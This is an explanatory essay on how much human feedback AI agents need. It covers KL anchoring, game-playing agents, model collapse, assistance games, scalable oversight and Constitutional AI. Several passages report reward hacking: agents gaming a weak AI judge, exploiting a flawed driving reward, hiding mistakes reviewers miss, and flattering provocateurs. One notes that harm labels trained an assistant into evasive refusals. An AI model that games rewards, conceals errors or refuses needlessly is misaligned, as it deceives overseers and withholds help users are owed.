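If the view is right, demonstrations should lose their value first, once the agent performs a task as well as the people demonstrating it. Preference labels should stay useful longer, until labellers can no longer recognise the agent's best answers. Both changes should come first in areas such as formal mathematics and programming, where checking an answer takes seconds, and last in areas where results take years. A laboratory would still need some feedback about what people want, but much of it could come from users, whom it doesn't have to pay.

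The money saved on human feedback would go mainly to computing. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its infrastructure, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

The prediction for spending on RL environments is less clear. In the short run, a laboratory that moves from expert opinions to automatic checks needs more environments. But Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn increasingly from signals that already exist in the world, which would make purpose-built graders less necessary too. That part of the prediction would be wrong if laboratories had to keep hiring more people to write graders as their agents improved, even if they no longer bought preference labels.

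## The view that human data mainly keeps an agent close to human behaviour

Some researchers expect human data to keep a small but lasting role. In their view, the agent gets its skill from autonomous learning, and a roughly fixed amount of human data stops it from drifting into behaviour that people can't use or understand. AlphaGo Zero could play moves that no person would choose, because its opponents didn't have to understand them, but a self-driving car that invents its own rules about who goes first at a junction will cause accidents, however well it steers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) argue that human driving data may work best as a "lightweight anchor", rather than as the main training signal, when simulation is cheap and some clear measures of good behaviour exist.

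If this view is right, the first human examples are very valuable and later ones are worth almost nothing, however strong the agent becomes. A laboratory's spending on human data would stay about the same while its spending on computing grew.

### How the anchor works

Researchers first train a model to imitate people's recorded behaviour. This model, called the reference policy, gives a probability for each action in each situation. The agent then learns to maximise

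expected reward − β × KL(agent ‖ reference)

The second term is the KL penalty from RLHF, with β as its weight, except that it measures the agent's average drift from a model of human behaviour and not simply from the agent's starting point. The best possible agent is

agent(a) = reference(a) × exp(reward(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, is short. Call the policy in this formula the target. Solving the formula for the reward and substituting the result into the objective gives

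β log Z − β × KL(agent ‖ target)

The first term doesn't depend on the agent. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the agent does best by matching the target exactly. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference as a prior belief about what to do and the reward as evidence that updates it.

Suppose a car meets oncoming traffic where the road narrows. Human drivers wait 90% of the time, squeeze through 9% and mount the pavement 1%. The designer's reward counts only the time saved.

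| Action | Human reference | Reward | Agent at β = 1 | Agent at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90% | 0 | 74% | 3% |
| Squeeze through | 9% | 1 | 20% | 14% |
| Mount the pavement | 1% | 2 | 6% | 84% |

At the higher β, the agent still usually waits. At the lower β, it nearly always goes onto the pavement, because the designer forgot to include pedestrians in the reward and the anchor to human behaviour is now too weak to offset that mistake. The anchor can limit how far the agent will go to exploit a bad reward, but it doesn't correct the reward, and sometimes it doesn't limit the exploitation either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that no penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1 stopped an agent from gaming a weak AI judge.

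The formula also limits what the agent can discover. An action that the reference never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that with rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty stops any output from becoming more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. At β = 0.1 that is about 22,000 times, so a brilliant move that people play once in a million turns could reach a probability of only about 2%. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) describes this as a performance ceiling. An agent meant to surpass people therefore needs a small β, which also weakens the anchor.

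### Why games with partners are different

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent if the game is balanced. Well-designed self-play with enough computing power converges on this strategy, so the agent doesn't need to know how people play.

This guarantee disappears when the agent has to cooperate. Two cars approaching each other on an unmarked road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Two copies of an agent that train together will settle on one side, but nothing in the reward favours the side that local drivers use. More practice makes the agent better at its own convention without making it switch. A few minutes of watching traffic would show it which side to use, since the choice is a single bit of information. This is probably why a little human data can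 teach an agent conventions that it can't learn from a great deal of self-play.

The board game Diplomacy offers a test of this view. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and each needs temporary allies to make progress. One player's army can support another's attack only if both players write matching orders. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they must guess one another's intentions from their moves.

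Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 78% against top human players after an adjustment for luck. But in the seven-player game, where equal players would each score one seventh, or 14.3%, a single DORA scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program that learned from human games. SearchBot also fell below an equal share when it played alone against six copies of DORA, scoring 1.1%. DORA still did well against weaker human-like players, scoring 22.8% against six copies of a program that imitated humans.

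Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time from a different random starting point. One version scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, and 3.2% with the roles reversed. The two had the same rules, reward and learning method, but self-play had led them to incompatible conventions. The difficulty was therefore not that human players are especially irrational.

### Adding the human anchor

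In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added the penalty to the search that a program performs before each move, a method they called piKL. With a penalty weight of 0.1, their Diplomacy program predicted human moves as accurately as a pure imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% on score and 6% on accuracy.

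They found something similar in chess, where the strongest imitation model they used predicted 53.2% of moves by players rated around 1900. Adding moderate search raised this to 54.3%, but a search that relied less on the imitation model lowered it to 52.4%. Good players look ahead, so a program that also looks ahead a little plays more like them. Making the program stronger makes it less human-like only once the search moves far enough from the imitation model.

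The strongest evidence comes from games against people. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added the penalty to self-play training and entered the two resulting agents, both versions of Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd with 13%. The margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. However, three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

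Starting from human data was not enough to keep an agent close to human behaviour. One agent first learned to imitate people and then trained by self-play, with no penalty for departing from human play. It predicted human moves less accurately as training continued, and it scored 15% in a mixed group of programs. The Diplodocus agents, which were penalised throughout training for departing from a fixed model of human play, scored 28% and 29% in the same group.

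Diplodocus's use of the anchor suggests that the anchor does more than restrain the agent. When planning a move, Diplodocus models the other players as staying close to human habits to varying degrees, with penalty weights from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the opening turn, it chooses its own move using the smallest weight. So the human data mainly helps it predict the other players, and it is fairly free to respond in ways that people wouldn't.

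### StarCraft, where human data guided exploration

In StarCraft II, an agent has about 10^26 possible choices at each step and makes thousands of them per game, so an agent that experiments at random will almost never build an air force and use it well. Self-play therefore falls short in practice, although in theory it should be enough because the game is usually two-player and zero-sum.

DeepMind relied on human data throughout the training of AlphaStar, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They first trained an agent to imitate players in the top 22%, using 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept the agent's behaviour close to the imitator's, and in some games it also received a bonus for following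 a human player's order of construction. The final agent ranked above 99.8% of players.

In a smaller experiment on one map, the team measured how much each use of human data contributed. An agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, below the game's "very easy" computer opponent at 418. An agent trained only to imitate humans reached 936. Further training it with reinforcement learning raised the rating to 1,020. Adding the KL penalty raised it to 1,400, and also rewarding human strategies raised it to 1,540. The 380-point gain from the penalty implies that the agent would beat its unpenalised version in about nine games out of ten.

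In AlphaStar, the anchor helped the agent find good strategies rather than get along with people. More computing power or better exploration might replace that benefit, but computing alone can't reveal human conventions, such as which side of the road people drive on. AlphaStar therefore supports the view less well than Diplomacy does. It also used nearly a million games, which is not a small amount of data.

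### How little is enough for driving

Earlier attempts to anchor self-play in driving couldn't show how much human data it needs. One ran on a simulator so slow that 140 million steps took five days, and another used an anchor trained on all 500,000 scenarios in a dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company. Cornelisse and colleagues varied the amount. They fitted each anchor to between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving from the Waymo data and trained the agent on 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. (Their penalty reverses the two policies in the KL term, so the formula above doesn't describe its solution exactly.)

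They then tested the agents among recordings of human traffic. The last row of the table shows a leading imitation model for comparison.

| Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-play only) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
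| 52 days (imitation only) | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and another 29.5 hours made no clear difference to them. The remaining collisions were also less severe: 2.0% of at-fault collisions involved a change of speed above 15 miles an hour, compared with 23.3% without the human data. Cars trained with the data left larger gaps, gave way at junctions and took 64 steps to finish a journey, compared with 38 for the others.

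Agents trained with the anchor left the road more than twice as often as those trained by self-play alone. Total collisions kept falling slightly as the amount of data grew. A score for how closely the driving resembled human traffic rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and then stopped rising, while the imitation model reached 0.755. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that their simple anchor model was the limiting factor. If so, a better one might make use of more data.

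The thirty-minute figure also excludes some of what people contributed. Every simulated scene took its road layout, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings, so human traffic determined which situations the agent practised. In the test, recorded drivers followed their paths whatever the agent did. This made the test easier than a real road because they never took advantage of the agent's caution, but harder because they never braked to avoid it. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

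### When models train on their own output

A similar argument applies to training data. If each new model learns only from text the previous one wrote, quality can decline with each generation. This is called model collapse, and a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data. Suppose 1% of human answers contain a certain regional word. A sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A model that learns only from a sample without the word may never produce it, and later models can't recover it from that model's writing.

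*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if developers keep the original data and add synthetic data to it. A simple case shows why. Each model estimates one number, such as the average length of a human answer, and writes new answers centred on its estimate. Each batch of answers introduces a random error with a variance of 1. If every model sees only the latest batch, the errors add up, and the variance reaches 10 after ten generations. If the developers add each batch to all the previous ones, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data and adds only 1/100 to the variance. The total after ten generations is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/100, or about 1.55, and it never exceeds 1.65 however many generations follow.

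So a fixed stock of human data can be enough to prevent collapse, as this view predicts, but it doesn't make synthetic data as good as human data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data does worse than one trained on real data alone, and that using only the latest model's output alongside the real data is safe if the synthetic share is small. Another remedy is to add fresh human data in every round, which turns a fixed cost into a recurring one. These studies concern models that learn to reproduce a whole body of data. The steep loss when Ashok and May replaced the last 10% of human examples is a related effect, but it occurred within a single round of training.

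Filtering by a verifier works for a different reason, because the verifier adds information that the model lacks. If a proof checker discards every invalid proof, the next model won't learn from those errors, even though a model wrote all of its examples. But a checker that accepts any correct proof doesn't preserve variety. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes "entropy collapse", in which a model trained on checkable tasks commits early to a narrow set of outputs and stops exploring. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), models had no outside check and earned rewards for being confident in their own answers. Anchoring them with a KL penalty slowed the resulting collapse but didn't prevent it.

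A laboratory can also choose between keeping old data and penalising drift. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared the two while training a model on mathematics problems. Mixing in data from an earlier stage of training preserved the model's knowledge and harmed its mathematical performance less than a KL penalty did.

### Reasoning models without an anchor

Several developers have removed the penalty from the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This suggests that not every strong agent needs it. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training recipe, drops the penalty because a model that learns to reason can end up far from where it started. It also replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer, so there is less need to keep the agent near the answers that people once compared. *UloRL* (2025) follows the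 same recipe. *Magistral* (2025), from the company Mistral, drops the penalty because its models drifted a long way even with it, and keeping a copy of the reference model in use wasn't worth the extra computation.

The removal did no obvious harm to Mistral's model. Its score on a mathematics competition rose by nearly 50%, and its ability to follow instructions and interpret images stayed the same or improved. But in early experiments the models mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in a single answer. The answers were coherent, and a checker that looks only at the final number would accept them, but few users could read them. Mistral mostly fixed the language mixing by translating 10% of the problems into six other languages and adding a bonus, worth a tenth of the full reward for a correct answer, whenever an automatic classifier found that the problem, the reasoning and the answer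 were all in one language.

Mistral doesn't report whether a KL penalty would have prevented the mixing, so we can't conclude that the lack of one caused it. Still, it is the kind of drift this view predicts, because it mattered only to someone reading the model's explanation and not to whether a proof was correct. The remedy used very little human data, since people decided what they wanted and an automatic rule enforced it.

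Other developers keep the penalty, mainly to make training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a common training algorithm collapsed without it when rewards were rare. But the reference in that experiment was a recent copy of the agent, which had learned from scratch without imitating anyone. Nvidia also keeps a small penalty, and argues that removing it suits raw models better than ones that can already reason. Its researchers found that a fixed reference eventually holds the agent back, because the penalty grows until it outweighs the reward, so they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the agent. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets also work better in RLHF than a fixed penalty or one that weakens over time.

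After a few resets, the penalty no longer measures distance from human behaviour. It prevents sudden changes, but the agent can still drift any distance in small steps. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) trained agents to cooperate with people in the card game Hanabi. It used the same imitation of human players as the anchor throughout, instead of resetting it, specifically to prevent drift from human conventions.

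### Whether the cost stays fixed

For a single set of conventions, the amount of human data an agent needs seems close to fixed. The driving agent practised for decades of simulated time, and half an hour of human driving was still enough to make it much safer among people. But that half hour came from one company's dataset. Drivers in another country may keep to the other side of the road or treat a flashed headlight differently, so the agent would need a new sample of human driving there.

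The cost therefore depends on how many sets of conventions the agent has to learn and how often they change. If an office agent needed 30 minutes of demonstrations for each of 1,000 kinds of task, it would need 500 hours in total, which would cost $250,000 even at the $500 an hour that an expert oncologist can charge. A laboratory could easily afford that every year. However, office work may need far more than 30 minutes per task, and nobody has measured the amount as Cornelisse and colleagues did for driving. A stronger agent also takes on more kinds of work, so the total cost can grow with ability even if the amount of demonstration per task doesn't.

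Much of this data also costs less than the human feedback that laboratories usually buy. The StarCraft players played for their own reasons, and DeepMind later used the records of their games. Where such records exist, a laboratory can update the data that keeps its agent close to human behaviour without hiring anyone to judge answers.

The harder case is work that people have never done. There are no recordings of a person coordinating a thousand software agents for a week, so a reference policy would have to extrapolate from much smaller jobs. The policy could still reflect how people like to receive progress reports. But the laboratory would need to ask people what decisions they want the agent to make, because it couldn't learn this from their past behaviour.

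## The view that people stay necessary and set the pace

Only the patient knows whether they would accept six months of nausea for a slightly better chance of survival, and a hospital's AI agent can't work that out from medical data. Many researchers expect human feedback to stay valuable because of cases like this, but they often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that people are necessary, meaning that some information the agent needs exists only in people. The second is that people are a bottleneck, meaning that the agent can improve no faster than people supply that information.

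People can be necessary without being the bottleneck, and they can be the bottleneck without being necessary. The patient's answer is necessary, but it takes a minute and costs almost nothing. Waiting weeks for oncologists to grade an agent's treatment plans may be a bottleneck for a laboratory, but a good enough automatic check would remove it. If people are only necessary, a laboratory can keep buying a small amount of human feedback. If they are also the bottleneck, human feedback becomes more valuable at the margin as agents improve, because each hour of expert time makes more of the agent's work usable.

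### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent can't learn people's goals just by watching them, however closely, unless it assumes something about how rational they are. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, which can't identify the reward function because any reward function could produce any behaviour, given the right planner.

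They give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a big pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

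Watching Alice in other games would help, but only with further assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments reveals their reward function up to a constant, but the proof assumes how the person turns wants into choices. The review also describes researchers who assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve, and inferred what each server believed about the chances of different serves. An observer can't infer both a person's goal and their reasoning from behaviour alone, and has to assume one to infer the other.

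Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that absurd explanations are among the shortest, such as that a person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and always picks the worst way to get it, adds little more than two minus signs. They conjecture that a sensible explanation has to be longer than the shortest ones, because it must include facts such as that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

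The observer lacks normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People share enough of these to understand one another, and an agent has to get them from people. This supports the view that people stay necessary, but it doesn't show that a laboratory needs more labels, because a preference label is just one more choice to interpret. If labellers favour confident legal language, a million more of their labels won't show whether they value confidence or are misled by it. The laboratory needs a better assumption about its labellers, and one sentence may be enough to state it.

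### What one question is worth

An agent that doesn't know the goal can also ask. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human who knows the goal and a robot that doesn't. This is now called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal, so both gain when the human teaches the robot that goal.

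In their example, the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to its user and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. If the robot considers every value of θ equally likely, 90 of either item is worth 45 on average, so it does better to make 50 of each, which is worth 50.

Suppose the robot first asks which item the user values more, and the answer is paperclips. The average value of θ is now 0.75, and 90 paperclips are worth 67.5. The calculation is the same for staples, so this one-bit answer adds 17.5. Knowing θ exactly would raise the total only to 67.8, so all further questions together could add just 0.3.

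The value of asking also depends on how much the robot knows beforehand. The table shows what it would gain from learning θ exactly.

| Range of θ the robot considers possible | Value without asking | Value if it learns θ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50 | 67.8 | 17.8 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 50 | 56.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 50.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Halving the range cuts the gain by more than 60%. In the last row the robot is still unsure of θ, but no answer could change what it makes, so the question is worthless. If answering takes time that the user values at 5, the robot should ask only in the first two cases.

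Real goals are far more complicated than a choice between paperclips and staples. Earlier studies of assistance games had about ten possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10^400. Even so, if all those goals were equally likely, about 1,330 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right one, because each answer would halve the number remaining. At $10 an answer, they would cost about $13,300. Nobody can choose questions that well in practice, but the calculation shows that a huge number of possible goals doesn't by itself require a huge number of labels.

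The game also suggests that feedback people give on purpose can be worth more than records of what they do for themselves. In the version Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, the user gives feedback by making two items. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the user gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. The researchers also simulated a navigation task with 500 random goals, and the robot learned more from a simulated human that demonstrated in order to teach than from one that did the task as well as possible.

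However, people sometimes answer wrongly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once or first give a person the chance to stop it. Suppose an agent plans to delete some old files, and it estimates an 80% chance that this is worth 10 to the user and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Deleting them at once is worth 2 on average. If the user always judges correctly, asking first is worth 8 on average, a gain of 6, because the user blocks every harmful deletion.

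If the agent is instead 98% sure that the deletion is good, asking gains only 0.6. If the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the gain falls to 4.6 for the unsure agent and to −0.4 for the confident one, which would do better not to ask. The value of asking therefore depends on how unsure the agent is and how good a judge the person is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot working with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what that person wants.

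### Why the need comes back

If every user had the same fixed goal, a laboratory could ask its questions once and then stop. The original assistance game assumes one person whose goal never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) drops the assumption of a fixed goal and lets the person's private information differ in each round.

Old answers become less useful when preferences change. Suppose the office-supplies user's preference has a 10% chance of reversing each month. Making 90 of the old favourite is worthwhile only while there is at least a 61% chance that it is still the favourite. After seven months the chance falls below this, and the robot should go back to making 50 of each, as if the user had never answered.

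Disagreement is harder to deal with, because more feedback doesn't always settle it. Suppose one user ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. A reward model trained on the choices would score all three answers equally, even though none of the users is indifferent.

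When people know that the agent will combine their preferences, they may also have a reason to mislead it. Someone who slightly prefers staples can pretend to strongly prefer them, so that a robot trying to maximise everyone's total benefit makes staples. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which people show their preferences by choosing options for themselves. Pretending is then less attractive because it means choosing options they like less.

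*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the reward RLHF learns depends partly on how the developer combines people's choices. People have to decide whose wishes count and by how much, and a laboratory can't get that decision by buying more preference labels. When the question is what a particular user wants today, that user will often answer for free.

### Why checking may set the pace

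Stating a goal takes little time, so the argument that people are a bottleneck rests mainly on their having to check the work. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI whose work is too long or too expert for them to check unaided. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that supervision stops scaling when an agent acts faster than a person can review, or works outside the reviewer's expertise.

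Even if agents only get faster, human checking can become the bottleneck. Suppose an expert takes eight hours to write a report and a colleague takes two hours to check it. An agent that writes it instantly cuts the total from ten hours to two, and only quicker checking can reduce it further. The same applies to training if people have to grade each attempt.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on this difference. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling with the cost of computing, while human time limits how far the cost of checking the work can fall. This would explain why AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge the result in seconds. They also predict that the supply of qualified checkers will shrink, because automation removes the junior jobs in which experts learn their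 trade. These predictions come from a model, and the argument depends on checking staying expensive even as AI improves.

When the work is beyond the reviewer's expertise, an even split between two answers is hard to interpret. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that labellers may split evenly either because the answers are about equally good or because the difference is hard to see. A standard reward model treats both cases as a tie. If one of two treatment plans included a dangerous drug combination on page 30, busy labellers would still choose it half the time. In Xing's model, if labellers give half as much attention to a difference, the laboratory needs four times as many labels to learn which answer is better.

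Sometimes no number of labels is enough to rank the best answer first. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C is the worst, and a laboratory collects 100 labels for each pair. A beats B 55 times and C 55 times, because its advantages are subtle. B beats C 70 times, because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but B has 115 wins and A has 110, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives B the highest score. Xing constructs a similar case. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, also contain more circular preferences than chance would produce. Uneven attention would explain them, but so would disagreement between voters.

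Training can make the remaining mistakes harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake on such a task and reviewers notice 90 of them. If training on the reviewers' approval removes those 90, the agent will still make the other 10 but will appear to make none.

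Bowkis and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as agents produce more complex work, and conclude that training directly on human feedback isn't enough for these tasks. This complicates the bottleneck view because, if reviewers can't tell good work from bad, the shortage is of reliable judgement rather than labels, and hiring more reviewers won't help. The paper is about AI safety research, where it may be too dangerous to wait to see whether a mistake causes harm. In physics, by contrast, experiments have often corrected scientists' shared errors.

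Helping reviewers judge better is a possible solution, but evidence that it works is limited. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which assistance for human judges did no better overall than letting them consult the model freely. According to the paper, no published method was known to have done better with human judges and a modern frontier model. Checking an agent's work one step at a time has shown results mainly in mathematics and code, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*.

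Another approach is to divide the work among experts who each understand only part of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses labels that only rule an answer out. Suppose a case has five possible diagnoses, and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones, chosen at random. If the agent's diagnosis is wrong, there is a one-in-four chance that the specialist excludes it. So if specialists exclude the agent's diagnosis in 5% of cases, the agent's error rate must be about 20%. The laboratory can estimate this without finding anyone who knows the right diagnosis in every case.

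### Evidence from scientific work

Science is a good place to look for a bottleneck because it includes both easily checked problems and open-ended research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

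One would expect this gap if agents improve fastest where automatic checks can reward them, but it doesn't show that more human feedback would help close it. Agents might do badly at open-ended research because they have had too little practice at long projects, and better RL environments could provide that practice. Kapoor and colleagues emphasise a different bottleneck. They argue that human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI transforms society, which could be true even if laboratories stopped buying human labels.

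In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put into more research. They also reported having a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and spending substantial time verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation.

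This is good evidence that checking can become the limit, but only some of the checking is human judgement. A chemist with 20 untested compounds may be waiting for laboratory equipment rather than another chemist's opinion, and buying preference labels wouldn't shorten that wait. That part of the backlog fits Silver and Sutton's view just as well, since they also expect slow real-world results to hold agents back.

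In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the academics followed up by asking for clarification, checks or revisions. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. This suggests that experts' corrections remain useful on harder work, although some of the follow-ups may only have asked for an explanation of the answer. The academics made these corrections as part of their own research, so the developer didn't have to hire them.

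Companies that sell expert labels and RL environments also argue that human data is the bottleneck. They may be right, but they profit if labs believe it, so their forecasts deserve less weight than evidence from people who don't. The science survey is more persuasive because Google employees led it, and Google has little reason to exaggerate the limits of AI.

### What laboratories may not have to buy

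Critics of this view can accept that goals come from people and still doubt that laboratories need to keep paying people to supply them. A model's pretraining data includes novels, court judgments and advice columns, which describe what people did, why they did it and what they regretted. The model may have learned from these writers, without any human feedback, many of the normative assumptions that behaviour alone can't reveal. In the office-supplies example, such a model starts nearer the bottom of the table, where a question is worth little.

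Written principles can supply much of what is left. In *Constitutional AI*, for example, they replaced human labels of harm. A principle can also settle a question that people's choices between answers leave open. "Prefer the accurate answer, even if the other one sounds more confident" makes clear that confidence is not what the model's makers value, which ambiguous labels could not do, however many there were.

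However, principles need interpreting in cases their writers didn't foresee, and a model may misread one in the same way every time. Experiments with labels that a model generates for itself can partly test how well models apply principles. A patient can say what they would accept in exchange for a better chance of survival, which a model can't learn from pretraining or principles.

These replies are much weaker against the argument that checking is the bottleneck. A model can know exactly what patients want and still recommend a treatment that doesn't work, and a description of what they want won't reveal the mistake. Finding it takes a trial, an automatic check or someone who understands the treatment. An hour of the oncologist's time is worth paying for if the oncologist can find the mistake sooner or more cheaply than the alternatives. That depends on whether a person can still judge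 an agent that knows more medicine.

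## Whether AI preference labels match human ones

Before a laboratory pays an oncologist to compare two treatment plans, it would like to know whether a model would pick the same one. It can count how often the model and the oncologist agree, or it can train one agent on human labels and another on AI labels and ask people which agent they prefer. The results can differ, because the two agents may learn much the same behaviour even if their labels differ on many individual pairs. Comparing the agents comes closer to measuring what the laboratory cares about, but it costs far more.

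### Replacing human labels of harm

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues set out to replace human labels of harm. They started with an assistant that would help with almost anything. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. A program then prompted the assistant to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking and mentioned the legal risk. The program repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time using one of 16 written principles chosen at random. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

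This new model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another model read them as options A and B, along with a principle such as choosing what a wise, ethical and polite person would say. The label was the probability that this second model gave to each letter. A label of "70% A", for example, trains the reward model to treat the two answers as close. These graded labels led to a much better agent than all-or-nothing ones. The training data combined the AI labels on harm with 135,296 human labels on helpfulness, and the rest of the training followed ordinary RLHF.

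Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, but the comparison was biased against the human labels. When people had labelled harm for the older assistant, they often rewarded it for refusing to engage. For the final test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one. The human labels had therefore probably taught the older assistant to be evasive, which the new instructions penalised. The experiment shows that a laboratory can cheaply change the behaviour it trains for by rewriting a principle, but not that a model judges harm better than a person who follows the same instructions.

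AI labels also didn't prevent reward hacking. When training went on too long, the assistant began telling people who tried to provoke it that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### A direct comparison

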